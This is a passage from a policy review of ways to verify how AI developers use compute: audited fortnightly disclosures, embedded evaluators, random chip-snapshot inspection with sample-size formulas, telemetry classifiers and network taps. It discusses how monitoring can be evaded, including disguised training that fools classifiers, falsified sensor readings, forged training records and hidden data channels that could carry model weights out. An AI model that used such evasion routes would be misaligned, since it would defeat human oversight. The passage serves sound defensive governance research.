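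Larsen and Dean argue that additional audit measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is their own estimate for a system they are proposing, so no audit records exist to test it against. They also say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

The effect of the 6% error depends heavily on whether it is 6% of all the company's compute or 6% of the figure it reports. Suppose a company reports using exactly 15% of its compute for capabilities research, the level of the proposed cap. If the error can be 6% of all its compute, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% more capabilities research than the cap allows. In the example company, the excess would be equivalent to 30,000 H100s running for the whole fortnight. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share is at most about 16%, and the excess hardly matters.

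Auditing every fortnightly disclosure would also require more auditors. Illinois will require one audit per company per year, whereas a full audit every fortnight would mean 26. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) already says that audits will work only if the number of qualified auditors grows rapidly and they are credibly overseen. It would be cheaper to publish every fortnight and audit less often, with each audit covering all the disclosures since the previous one. A false figure might then go uncorrected for months, but the company would know that someone was going to check it.

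### Why most plans to slow AI need these figures

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on knowing how companies use their compute. For example, to enforce a rule that large training runs need its approval, a government has to establish that no data centre is carrying out an unapproved run, so it needs to know what all the chips are doing.

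The same problem arises with a rule that companies must wait some months before using a new model internally. An auditor would have to tell internal jobs from customer jobs, check that no internal job used the new model, and check that the company wasn't getting research done through the version it sells. Even a plan that only requires safeguards, such as monitoring of AI agents, needs a way to restrict companies that don't comply. A company could also switch off the safeguards on chips the auditor cannot see.

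Lifland also argues that pacing should both slow research and delay training runs. If a company keeps finding better algorithms while it waits for permission to train, the unused improvements accumulate. Capability may then jump when the run goes ahead, and rivals or foreign states may have stolen the improvements by then. An account of all research compute would include the experiments behind this build-up, which a count of large training runs would miss.

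The argument supports verification more strongly than publication. Lifland, who rates his confidence as medium, considers public figures desirable but less necessary than audited ones, and a regulator could enforce a cap with confidential reports. The argument also does not establish how often companies should report, since an auditor could verify the same cap every fortnight or every quarter.

Lifland and Larsen both publish through the AI Futures Project, a research group, so their agreement is weak evidence on its own. But *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a similar measure, a hard cap on the compute that companies use for internal research. It finds serious drawbacks in taxes on AI output, bans on data centres and six-month pauses in training. Enforcing the cap would require figures like those in the table.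 Another option, from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is a temporary pause during which companies might have to use all their compute for inference. Auditing would be simpler, because any research job would be a violation, but someone would still have to look for such jobs.

OpenAI has suggested a measure that could avoid much of this accounting. According to the newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models (models that have only been through pre-training) over time as a possible guide for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. An evaluator could measure it without knowing how the company divides its compute. But to be sure the company had shown them its best model, they would need to know what the rest of its chips had been doing.

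*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives an economic reason for companies to disclose how they divide all their compute, not only the share for safety research. In Gan's model, a company can take extra compute for safety research from either customers or capabilities research. Only the second choice delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays better services for customers. Two companies could therefore report the same increase in compute for safety research when only one had delayed new capabilities.

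The model also gives some reason to doubt that a cap on capabilities research would add much. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to early safety work lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. These figures depend on the chosen inputs, including how much service customers can be asked to give up, so they are weak evidence about any real company.

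### Daily publication

An earlier proposal, posted on an internet forum, would have companies publish audited compute figures roughly every day, split between training and inference and then broken down further. Its author expects the first company to reach human-level AI to secretly use as much compute as it can to extend its lead. Rivals would have strong reason to watch the daily figures and raise the alarm if they rose suddenly. The author also thinks people can agree more easily on what compute is than on what counts as a risk, and proposes severe penalties for executives to deter false reports.

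The proposal compares these figures to the cash flow that public companies already report. But US public companies report cash flow quarterly, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed letting them report half-yearly instead, according to Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026). The comparison is a good argument for outside audits and legal penalties, but it doesn't support daily reporting.

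Whether companies report spending or GPU-hours also matters. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's chip rentals are reportedly mostly long-term. OpenAI's daily bill might therefore hardly change if it moved half of its chips from serving customers to training. Daily figures in GPU-hours would show the move immediately, but the company would have to classify each day's jobs by the next day, leaving little time for the human review that Dean and Larsen rely on for difficult cases.

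### Voluntary publication

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US policy research organisation, want the government to be able to redirect compute too, but only after it has specified which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and at what level. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff towards customers, new applications or safety. The researchers are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they look for measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small.

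Their August 2026 recommendations on transparency cover five kinds of information: the science of AI progress, how well AI can automate particular research tasks, each company's progress towards automating its research, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that set out how its models should behave. They generally favour publishing this information, but in a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they oppose legal mandates for most of it. They would reserve mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour.

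One existing proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026. It would require periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use of models, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. Like the summaries under SB 53, these reports would be about risk.

A government that followed this advice might struggle to carry out the conditional plan. When a company crossed the threshold, officials would need to know how it had divided its compute before and whether that division then changed. Unless the company had volunteered the earlier figures, they would have nothing to compare against. Fist and colleagues do want the government and industry to develop verification technology now, including a data centre whose workloads outsiders can fully verify, so the tools might at least be ready.

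### Evaluators who stay inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having independent evaluators work inside the company as another way to keep up with rapid changes. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, these would be organisations such as METR, with ongoing access much like an employee's to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Gets a Push From Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outsiders inspect more of their work, while Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but did not commit SpaceXAI. OpenAI has since announced that it will allow embedded evaluators in at least some form, according to *AI #197*.

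An evaluator who visits the company every day doesn't have to wait for the end of a reporting period. If the company moves 100,000 chips to research, the evaluator may hear about it the same week and can ask the staff why. The evaluator can also look into matters that a compute account leaves out, such as whether researchers are ignoring a failed safety test.

But readers outside the company learn nothing unless the evaluators publish what they find. A small team with access to meetings and internal messages would struggle to account for 168 million hours of chip time without a log like Dean and Larsen's. The pressure on auditors that Saurous described may be stronger for people who work alongside the company's staff every day.

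Someone also has to choose the evaluators. *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion of the commitments, brings up "METR's monopoly on trust" and the $10 million in funding for CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

Embedded evaluators and compute disclosures carry less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown. Holland & Knight warn that US antitrust law may treat an agreement between rivals to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. A company can admit evaluators or publish its figures without making an agreement with a rival. The evaluators could also audit the disclosures, so the company would not have to bring in a new team every fortnight.

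### What a fortnightly figure adds to a quarterly one

Suppose the example company has promised to keep capabilities at 20% of its compute. It uses 14% of its compute on capabilities for eleven weeks and 53% for the other two. The average over the 13 weeks is 20%, so the company would appear to have kept its promise if it disclosed only a quarterly figure. But in those two weeks, at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of capabilities work, enough for a training run above the American thresholds. A disclosure for that fortnight would show 53%. If the burst fell half in one reporting period and half in the next, both disclosures would show about 34%, still well above the promised level.

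A quarterly report that gave a separate figure for each fortnight would reveal the same burst, but later. If the burst came at the start of the quarter, the public would learn of it at least eleven weeks after it ended. A regulator that can tolerate this delay could ask for fewer reports and still get fortnightly figures. It also has to state the period over which a cap applies, because a cap on the quarterly average would allow the burst.

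Figures for shorter periods are noisier. The capabilities share might rise because customers use the service less over a holiday, or fall because a new model attracts many users. New chips raise the idle share until they are running. Suppose the capabilities share normally varies from one fortnight to the next with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the variations are independent, the average of six fortnights has a standard deviation of about two points. A lasting rise of four points would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in a single fortnight but would stand out in the average.

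Readers of fortnightly figures can work out that average, so they lose no information, but they risk more false alarms. Suppose a regulator follows five companies and investigates whenever a figure is more than two standard deviations above normal for its interval. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of honest figures will trigger an investigation. The regulator would then have one false alarm every two years or so with quarterly figures, three a year with fortnightly figures, and about 42 a year with daily ones. Three investigations a year seem manageable, but 42 would probably lead officials to ignore the alarms.

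Publishing more often does not correct wrong labels. A company that consistently and falsely reports 5% of its compute as safety research will do so in all 26 disclosures of the year, and averaging them will not remove the error. The fortnightly figures would still show a sudden shift, because a constant error does not affect the change from one disclosure to the next. A company that relabels a little more of its research each fortnight would be harder to detect, since no single disclosure would look unusual.

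## Random inspection of chips and their logs

Random inspection relies on records that chips make automatically, which inspectors check on a small sample of chips, whereas compute disclosures rely on logs that the company keeps and labels itself. The fullest design is in Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It is meant to let governments detect a large forbidden training run even when a state with skilled hackers is hiding it. Chips save pieces of the model they are training, developers keep a record of each training run, and governments maintain a register of who owns which chip. Shavit presents the design as an outline with unsolved problems.

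### From a memory snapshot to a training record

A frontier model is too large for the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. The chips update their shards after every training step, so any chip in the run holds a current piece of the model. A shard contains so many numbers that a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

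Shavit wants the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, to occasionally save this piece of the weights, called a shard. At a random moment, the firmware freezes the chip, copies the shard to the developer's own storage and computes a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact data will produce. The firmware then stores the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The weights stay with the developer, who can't substitute other weights later because their hash would not match. The moment has to be random because a developer who knew it in advance could load fake weights just before.

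Inspectors can't learn anything from a hash about the run that produced it, so the developer has to keep what Shavit calls a training transcript: the code and settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the whole model at regular points. For every hash that inspectors find, the developer must supply a transcript that leads to the hashed shard. The verifier can then determine how much compute the run used, what data went into it and how capable the model is. Developers must supply transcripts for small runs too, because inspectors can't tell from a single shard whether the run was large or small.

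*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes another use for such records. A developer might work out a banned training method in a small secret data centre, then need a large, monitored one to train a model with it. Inspectors who reviewed the code at the large site could recognise the method. This proposal has developers submit all their code for review, whereas Shavit's verifier receives only hashes and the results of agreed tests.

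The verifier draws serial numbers at random from the register. An inspector visits the data centre, or the developer sends the chips to a neutral site, which may suit a state that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centres. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The tampering check is necessary because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. According to Shavit, most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

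### Why a few dozen chips can reveal a run on thousands

Any chip in the run can hold the evidence, and inspectors need to find only one that does. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly trains a model on 3,819 of them. A randomly drawn chip has a 3.8% chance of belonging to the run, and about a 3.6% chance of also holding a snapshot from it. A single inspection has about a 96.4% chance of finding nothing, but the chance that 63 inspections all find nothing is 0.964^63, or about 10%. These odds depend on the share of the developer's chips that are in the run, so 63 inspections would also be enough if the developer had a million chips and used 38,190 of them.

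Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect is:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days, so it is the inspection interval.
- p is the detection probability that the verifier wants.
- H is the training compute, in FLOP, above which a run counts as large.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
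- T is the number of days that the developer takes to perform H FLOP.
- C is the number of chips that the developer owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots that a chip saves per day.

A run that performs H FLOP in T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, which is a share H/(aTC) of the developer's chips. The chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). Multiplying it by the share of chips gives q, the chance that inspecting one chip exposes the run.

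If the verifier inspects n chips, the chance that every inspection misses the run is (1 − q)^n. Keeping this at or below 1 − p takes at least ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q) inspections. The formula multiplies this number by Tm/T because the verifier can spread the inspections over the run's T/Tm monitoring periods.

The guarantee covers only training runs of at least 2H FLOP, twice the limit. A snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before the limit, so the formula counts only snapshots from the second H FLOP. To make the guarantee start at 10^25 FLOP, a verifier must therefore set H to 5 × 10^24, which roughly doubles the sample. Shavit thinks missing a violation of less than twice the limit may do little harm, because models improve slowly with extra compute.

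### A developer with 100,000 chips

In one of Shavit's examples, H is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the computing power he projects for training a model with 280 billion weights. The developer owns 100,000 H100s, each performing 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The verifier inspects monthly and wants a 90% chance of detection. T is 30 days, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average.

The run needs at least 9.9 × 10^24 / (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) = 3,819 chips, or 3.8% of the total. A chip has a 95% chance of saving a snapshot within 30 days, so q is 3.6%. The formula gives 62.3 chips a month, or about 758 a year. Shavit's table gives 771, which matches the approximation ln(1 − q) ≈ −q. This approximation works well for small q but overstates the sample size when q is large.

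His table also covers other sizes of run, with the same snapshot rate and detection probability:

| Run to detect | H (FLOP) | Chips to inspect per year, out of 100,000 | Chips to inspect per year, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
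| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected model, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | too large for this developer | 58 |

Random inspection therefore takes little work for the largest runs and a lot for small ones. To detect a run the size of GPT-3, inspectors would have to examine almost a quarter of the developer's chips every year. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives only about 1,130 inspections a year for a site the size of Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

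These figures assume that the secret run uses every chip at full speed, so it needs the fewest chips and is hardest to detect. At 40% utilisation, it would need 9,549 chips, and the sample would fall from 758 to about 295 chips a year. Shavit also assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but according to Epoch AI, major AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats for training, which roughly double a chip's speed. A full-speed run in 8-bit arithmetic would need half as many chips as one in 16-bit, and inspectors would have to examine about 1,530 chips a year.

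The developer might try to avoid detection by training on fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then have more monitoring periods in which to find one of those chips. Shavit calculates that this lowers the detection probability by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long. In the example, training on 38 chips for more than eight years would reduce the probability only from 90% to 89.6%.

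Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely. If the developer trains on 38,190 chips for three days, each chip has only a 26% chance of saving a snapshot, but there are ten times as many. The chance that one inspection exposes the run rises from 3.6% to 9.9%.

Sharing the run among several companies hides it better. If ten companies each have 100,000 chips and contribute 382 of them, a verifier who inspects only one company needs about ten times the original sample. Shavit proposes treating all the companies, or all the countries, as a single developer and sampling from their combined chips. That takes many more inspections than checking one company, so he expects it to be feasible only for the largest runs.

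### What more frequent checks cost

With the same 100,000 chips, the formula gives these results for different inspection intervals:

| Inspection interval | Chips per inspection round | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 62.3 | 758 |
| 10 days | 31.4 | 1,146 |
| 1 day | 21.1 | 7,694 |

Daily checks require ten times as many inspections a year as monthly ones. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has only a 9.5% chance of saving one on a given day, so most inspected chips from the secret run would hold no new evidence. If the chips saved three snapshots a day, daily checks would take 758 inspections a year, the same as monthly checks at the original rate. In the formula, the yearly total depends on the snapshot rate and the inspection interval only through their product, f × Tm, which is the average number of snapshots per monitoring period. A verifier who shortens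 the interval therefore has to increase the snapshot rate in proportion or carry out many more inspections.

Taking snapshots more often slows down training. The chips in a run work in step, so all of them may have to wait while one is frozen. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a run on 3,819 chips has 382 freezes a day, or about one every four minutes. At three per chip per day, it has one every 7.5 seconds. If each freeze stopped the whole run for a second, the share of training time lost would rise from 0.4% to 13%. Even at the lower rate, a run on 100,000 chips would have 10,000 freezes a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. Shavit suggests setting the rate as low as the formula allows. He also mentions having a central server order less frequent snapshots, but then the developer might learn of the order in time to replace the weights.

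The tenfold increase arises partly because the formula conservatively counts only snapshots from the current monitoring period. Hashes from earlier periods remain on the chip, and Shavit acknowledges in an appendix that chips are more likely to hold a snapshot's hash in later periods. If inspectors can read all the old hashes, about 1,030 inspections a year, spread evenly over every day, would give a 90% chance of exposing the run within the 30 days in which it performs its second H FLOP. That is only a third more inspections than under the monthly scheme.

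Catching the run early would still take many inspections. To have a 90% chance of exposing it within three days after it passes H, inspectors would need to check about 112 chips a day, or 41,000 a year, because few chips would have saved a snapshot by then. At three snapshots a day, they would need to check only 20 chips a day, or about 7,300 a year. The snapshot rate therefore matters most when the verifier needs to detect a run quickly.

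None of these calculations determines when in the period the inspections should happen. They require that the developer can't predict which chips the verifier will draw, because otherwise the developer could keep those chips out of the secret run.

### A world inspectorate

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor every AI chip in the world. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. To have a 90% chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

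An inspector who checks 1,000 chips a year has to check about four every working day. That rate is an assumption, and Shavit recommends practice inspections partly to get better cost estimates. His estimate of 232 inspectors also leaves out the people and computers needed to verify the training records, so the comparison with the IAEA makes the task look easier than it is.

Shavit's 10 million chips were equivalent to 30 million H100s, but manufacturers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. For that stock, the formula would have required 153,000 inspections a year with H set at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With H set at the American states' threshold of 10^26, it would have required about 15,300, which 15 inspectors could carry out. These laws impose duties on developers of models above the thresholds rather than banning such models, but a treaty could adopt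 the same numbers as limits.

If the stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year, the latest rate that Epoch AI reported, and the thresholds stay fixed, the inspectorate has to grow equally fast:

| End of year | Stock (million H100-equivalents) | Inspections per year, H = 10^25 | Inspectors | Inspections per year, H = 10^26 | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 153,000 | 153 | 15,300 | 15 |
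| 2026 (projected) | 52 | 397,000 | 397 | 39,700 | 40 |
| 2027 (projected) | 135 | 1,030,000 | 1,030 | 103,000 | 103 |
| 2028 (projected) | 352 | 2,690,000 | 2,690 | 269,000 | 269 |

Computing capacity may also grow faster. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown by an average factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the 10^25 threshold would require about 5.5 million inspections a year by the end of 2028.

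The formula is the same whether growth comes from more chips or faster ones, because a secret run needs fewer of the faster chips, so it is harder to find among the rest. In a mixed stock, though, a developer would use its fastest chips for the secret run, so the verifier should sample those more often.

With a threshold of 10^25, random inspection would soon require an organisation far larger than the IAEA's inspectorate of 2021. At 10^26, it remains manageable for several years even if governments never raise the threshold.

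### Whether a training record proves anything

Finding a snapshot is useful only if the verifier can tell a true training record from a false one. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so Shavit builds on a method called proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model), starts from the first of each pair and repeats the training steps between them with the recorded data. The result should be very close to the second checkpoint but not identical, because tiny differences in how chips round numbers make even faithful repetitions of the same steps give slightly different results.

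Jia and colleagues designed the method for ownership disputes, in which a forger has a copy of the finished model but not its history. A developer hiding a forbidden run knows the true history, and may be willing to spend more compute on a forgery than the run took. Other researchers had already fooled the original method. Shavit sets two requirements for a suitable proof. Verification must take no more than a set time, and producing a false record that reliably passes must take any forger at least a second set time, preferably much longer than the first. He leaves finding such a proof to future work.

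He offers some partial defences. Verifiers could require developers to generate a model's starting weights with a public method and a short random seed, so that one long run couldn't pass as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. They could also require developers to commit to their data and settings before training starts, by having the chips log a hash of them. Developers can't know at that point when the chips will save snapshots or what the weights will be, so they can't prepare a false record to match. But this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its training data during training. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

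*SciCheck* (2026) saves a lot of storage in this process, since a large model's checkpoints may take up terabytes each. The person training a model divides the run into segments and, after each epoch (a pass through the training data), publishes a single hash that commits them to all of that epoch's checkpoints. A random draw, made only after the hash is published, determines which segments the verifier will repeat. The person keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. The saving would be smaller for large language models, which often see most of their data only once.

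*OVIG* (2026) allows for differences between honest repetitions of the same training. It compares gradients, the adjustments that each training step makes to the weights, and accepts differences up to a limit set from experience. The paper explains that verifiers can't demand exact repetition because heavily optimised training software rarely gives identical results twice. They can't demand a mathematical proof either, because cryptographic proofs still take too much computation for routine training of large models.

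A forger can also exploit the random choice of segments. Baker and colleagues warn that random checks would probably miss forgeries that are false only at rare transition points. If one segment in 10,000 is false, repeating 60 randomly chosen segments has a 0.6% chance of finding it. Random inspection works better for chips, because a large run leaves evidence on thousands of them. To find false segments, the verifier would do better to look for suspicious jumps between checkpoints first. Shavit suggests that developers disclose the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which would help the verifier choose where to look.

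The repetitions would run in a data centre that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would supply its data and weights there, and the verifier would learn only whether the record passed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Rival states may find building it harder than sending inspectors to look at chips.

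### What remains unbuilt

The formula assumes that every chip in a secret run saves accurate snapshots. For this to hold, chips would have to reject any firmware that the chipmaker had not approved, and the chipmaker would have to approve only versions that save these snapshots. A verifier who suspects that a state and its chipmaker are working together would also need to examine the firmware and the chip design.

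The firmware also has to find the weights in the chip's memory, and different training programs store them in different places. It has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until researchers solve that problem, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. His guarantee would then apply only to the chips that the developer allows the verifier to monitor, and governments would have to press developers to allow monitoring of more chips.

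Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of saving weights on the chip as medium and expect it to take one to five years. They see promise in a separate secure processor that could take the snapshots, attached to the chip inside a casing that destroys it if someone tampers with it. They think one version could fit existing chips and be ready in less than two years. Most of the other verification methods they review also need years of research.

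Ansari is less optimistic about related devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that cryptographic proofs of training and meters that count a chip's operations need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to spread widely. Counting from the estimate's publication in April 2026, they would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034. H100s already contain counters for operations and memory use, but these are meant for finding faults, and a hostile owner could interfere with them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that issue signed certificates of how much work they have done. These would help to verify reports at a compute threshold, but a certificate of quantity alone would not show what data the developer had used.

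Ansari and Shavit agree that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves traces an inspector can find. This makes the chips easier to design but harder to inspect. If the developer has tampered with every chip in its secret run, and inspectors miss half of the tampered chips they examine, they need about twice as many inspections for the same chance of detection.

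The register of chips would be easiest to start at the factories. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make sufficiently advanced chips, and inspectors could follow each chip from there to its owner. He worried that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation, many without the necessary security features and some impossible to trace. Millions are now in circulation. Verifiers cannot select a chip for inspection if it is missing from the register, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025.

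*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off known chips that inspectors can't monitor adequately. Inspectors or other approved methods would continually verify that the chips stay off. Inspectors could do this without new firmware or training records, but owners couldn't use the chips even for permitted work.

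## Continuous measurement with sampled checks

An inspector gains little from daily visits if each chip saves a snapshot only every ten days on average, as in Shavit's example. To avoid this problem, some researchers propose recording evidence continuously and examining only a sample of it. Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, summarizes this approach as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The verifier can then check in December what a chip did in March, as long as someone has kept the record.

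### Reading the chips' own sensors

NVIDIA's chips already measure their own activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these measurements are enough to tell training from other work. Once a second, they read nine values from each chip: how busy its processors and memory were, how much memory was in use, its power draw and temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over its link to the rest of the computer. The values contain none of the program, the weights or the training data.

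They carried out 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a successor to the H100. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to decide whether a stretch (or "window") of readings came from training. With 30-second windows, it was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not been trained on.

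Training is recognisable partly because it takes more energy than inference to process the same amount of text. Inference only computes a prediction, while training also works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight. This extra step takes about twice as much computation as the prediction, so training needs about three times as much energy in total. A developer can't avoid this without giving up the weight adjustments.

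The classifier also uses how readings change over time, so it needs several in a row. A single reading can't reliably distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference set-ups on one version of the H100, and in 35% of them the balance between calculation and memory traffic was within the range for training. The classifier's accuracy was 98.15% with 5-second windows and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows from 15 seconds to two minutes. Windows longer than 15 seconds barely improve accuracy, though even a two-minute detection delay is negligible for a training run that lasts weeks.

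At these percentages, a large data centre would still produce many false alarms. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. If that rate applies to each 30-second window, a site with 100,000 chips that only serve customers would produce about 8.8 million false alarms a day. At a site where 1% of the windows really are training, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The verifier would have to combine results, for example by investigating only when many connected chips look like training for hours. That works well if the errors are random, but if a customer's job resembles training throughout, more windows won't help and someone will have to look at the job itself.

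### Disguised training, and conditions nobody has tested

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training as other work in 421 of the runs. Over five rounds they improved the disguises and the classifier in turn, producing 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. On families it had not been trained on, it was right 95.2% of the time on average, or 92.2% if the average includes the two families designed with knowledge of how the classifier works. It detected only 43% of the training in the harder of those two families and 87% in the other. These lower detection rates are a reason for a verifier to keep its own classifier secret, although Rahman and Tajdari want other researchers to attack theirs and publish what they find.

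On machines with several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training. This is the most relevant result for frontier models, but the largest machine had eight chips and the largest model trained had 70 billion weights. A frontier run uses thousands of machines, which exchange data over a different kind of network from the one inside each machine. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain recognisable in such runs, but they have not tested this. They also tested only NVIDIA chips, not Google's TPUs, and covered a narrower range of work than a real data centre handles.

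The study assumes that the readings are genuine. A cloud company that monitors its customers can mostly rely on that assumption, because the customers don't control the machines' basic software. A developer that owns its chips could make them report false values. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a working system needs a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors, signed transmission to the verifier and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software, all of which depend on further hardware development.

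An outside power meter would make false readings harder to sustain. In a test on one desktop computer during ordinary work, a meter at the wall socket showed power rising by 0.97 watts for every extra watt that the chip reported. A developer who falsified the chip's power reading would therefore have to explain the mismatch with the meter.

Nobody knows yet how far apart the readings can safely be. The study sampled about once a second throughout and left the minimum safe rate to later work. In the meantime, there is little reason to measure less often, because the readings take up little storage. Nine readings a second from each of 100,000 chips add up to about 78 billion a day. At four bytes each, they would take up 311 gigabytes, so a single 28-terabyte hard drive would hold three months of them.

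### Recording network traffic

Sensor readings can show that a chip is probably training a model, but not which model or for what purpose. Cankaya doubts that this would be enough for an agreement between rival states. Such an agreement might ban certain uses of AI or allow only approved models, and the share of compute used for training reveals little about either. He wants evidence that identifies every piece of work a model does.

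He would collect it with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Financial exchanges already use them: Deutsche Börse has installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its trading traffic. For inference, Cankaya would draw a boundary around each group of a few hundred AI chips and tap the cables that connect the group to everything else. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the taps on the links between the data centre and the outside world. The checking then works like this:

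1. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer receives a copy of everything the tap sends, to make sure that no secrets leave with them.
2. The developer stores the traffic itself, with a list of what each part contains, such as an answer to a customer.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the developer has to feed the matching traffic, and whatever is needed to repeat the work, into a sealed-off group of computers inside the data centre.
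4. At least three sets of computers, one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party, repeat the work and compare the result with the record.
5. If they agree, they release a short verdict and nothing else.

The developer fails the check if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match the hash. If the repeated work gives a different result, the cause may be a false record or a technical fault, and the two sides investigate.

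As with Shavit's snapshots, the developer commits to the records before learning which ones the verifier will draw, so any false record could be caught. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a developer can't be sure that a trick that works today will still work next year. These checks are possible only while the developer keeps the traffic. Until May 2026, a US government rule required federal civilian agencies at the highest level of security logging to keep complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours. If an AI agreement set the same period, a verifier who drew samples once a week could check at most three days out of seven.

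The two sides also have to agree on the size of a batch. Cankaya and colleagues point out that if the tap produced one hash a month, the developer would have to repeat a month of work to answer a single check. Smaller batches reduce the work per check but produce more hashes to store.

Repeating the work gives the strongest evidence when the result is identical to the original, which is rare for training. Cankaya argues that inference is easier to repeat exactly, provided that the developer records the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests each chip processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment. Small differences between the original and repeated results matter because a developer could hide information in them. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, the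 answers from a site with 200,000 chips could carry about 40 megabits of hidden data a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

### How many records to check

The calculation is the same as for inspecting chips. If a share e of the developer's records is false and the verifier draws k records independently, all k are true with probability (1 − e)^k. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore

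P = 1 − (1 − e)^k

With 1% false records and 300 checks, P is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95.1%, however many records there are.

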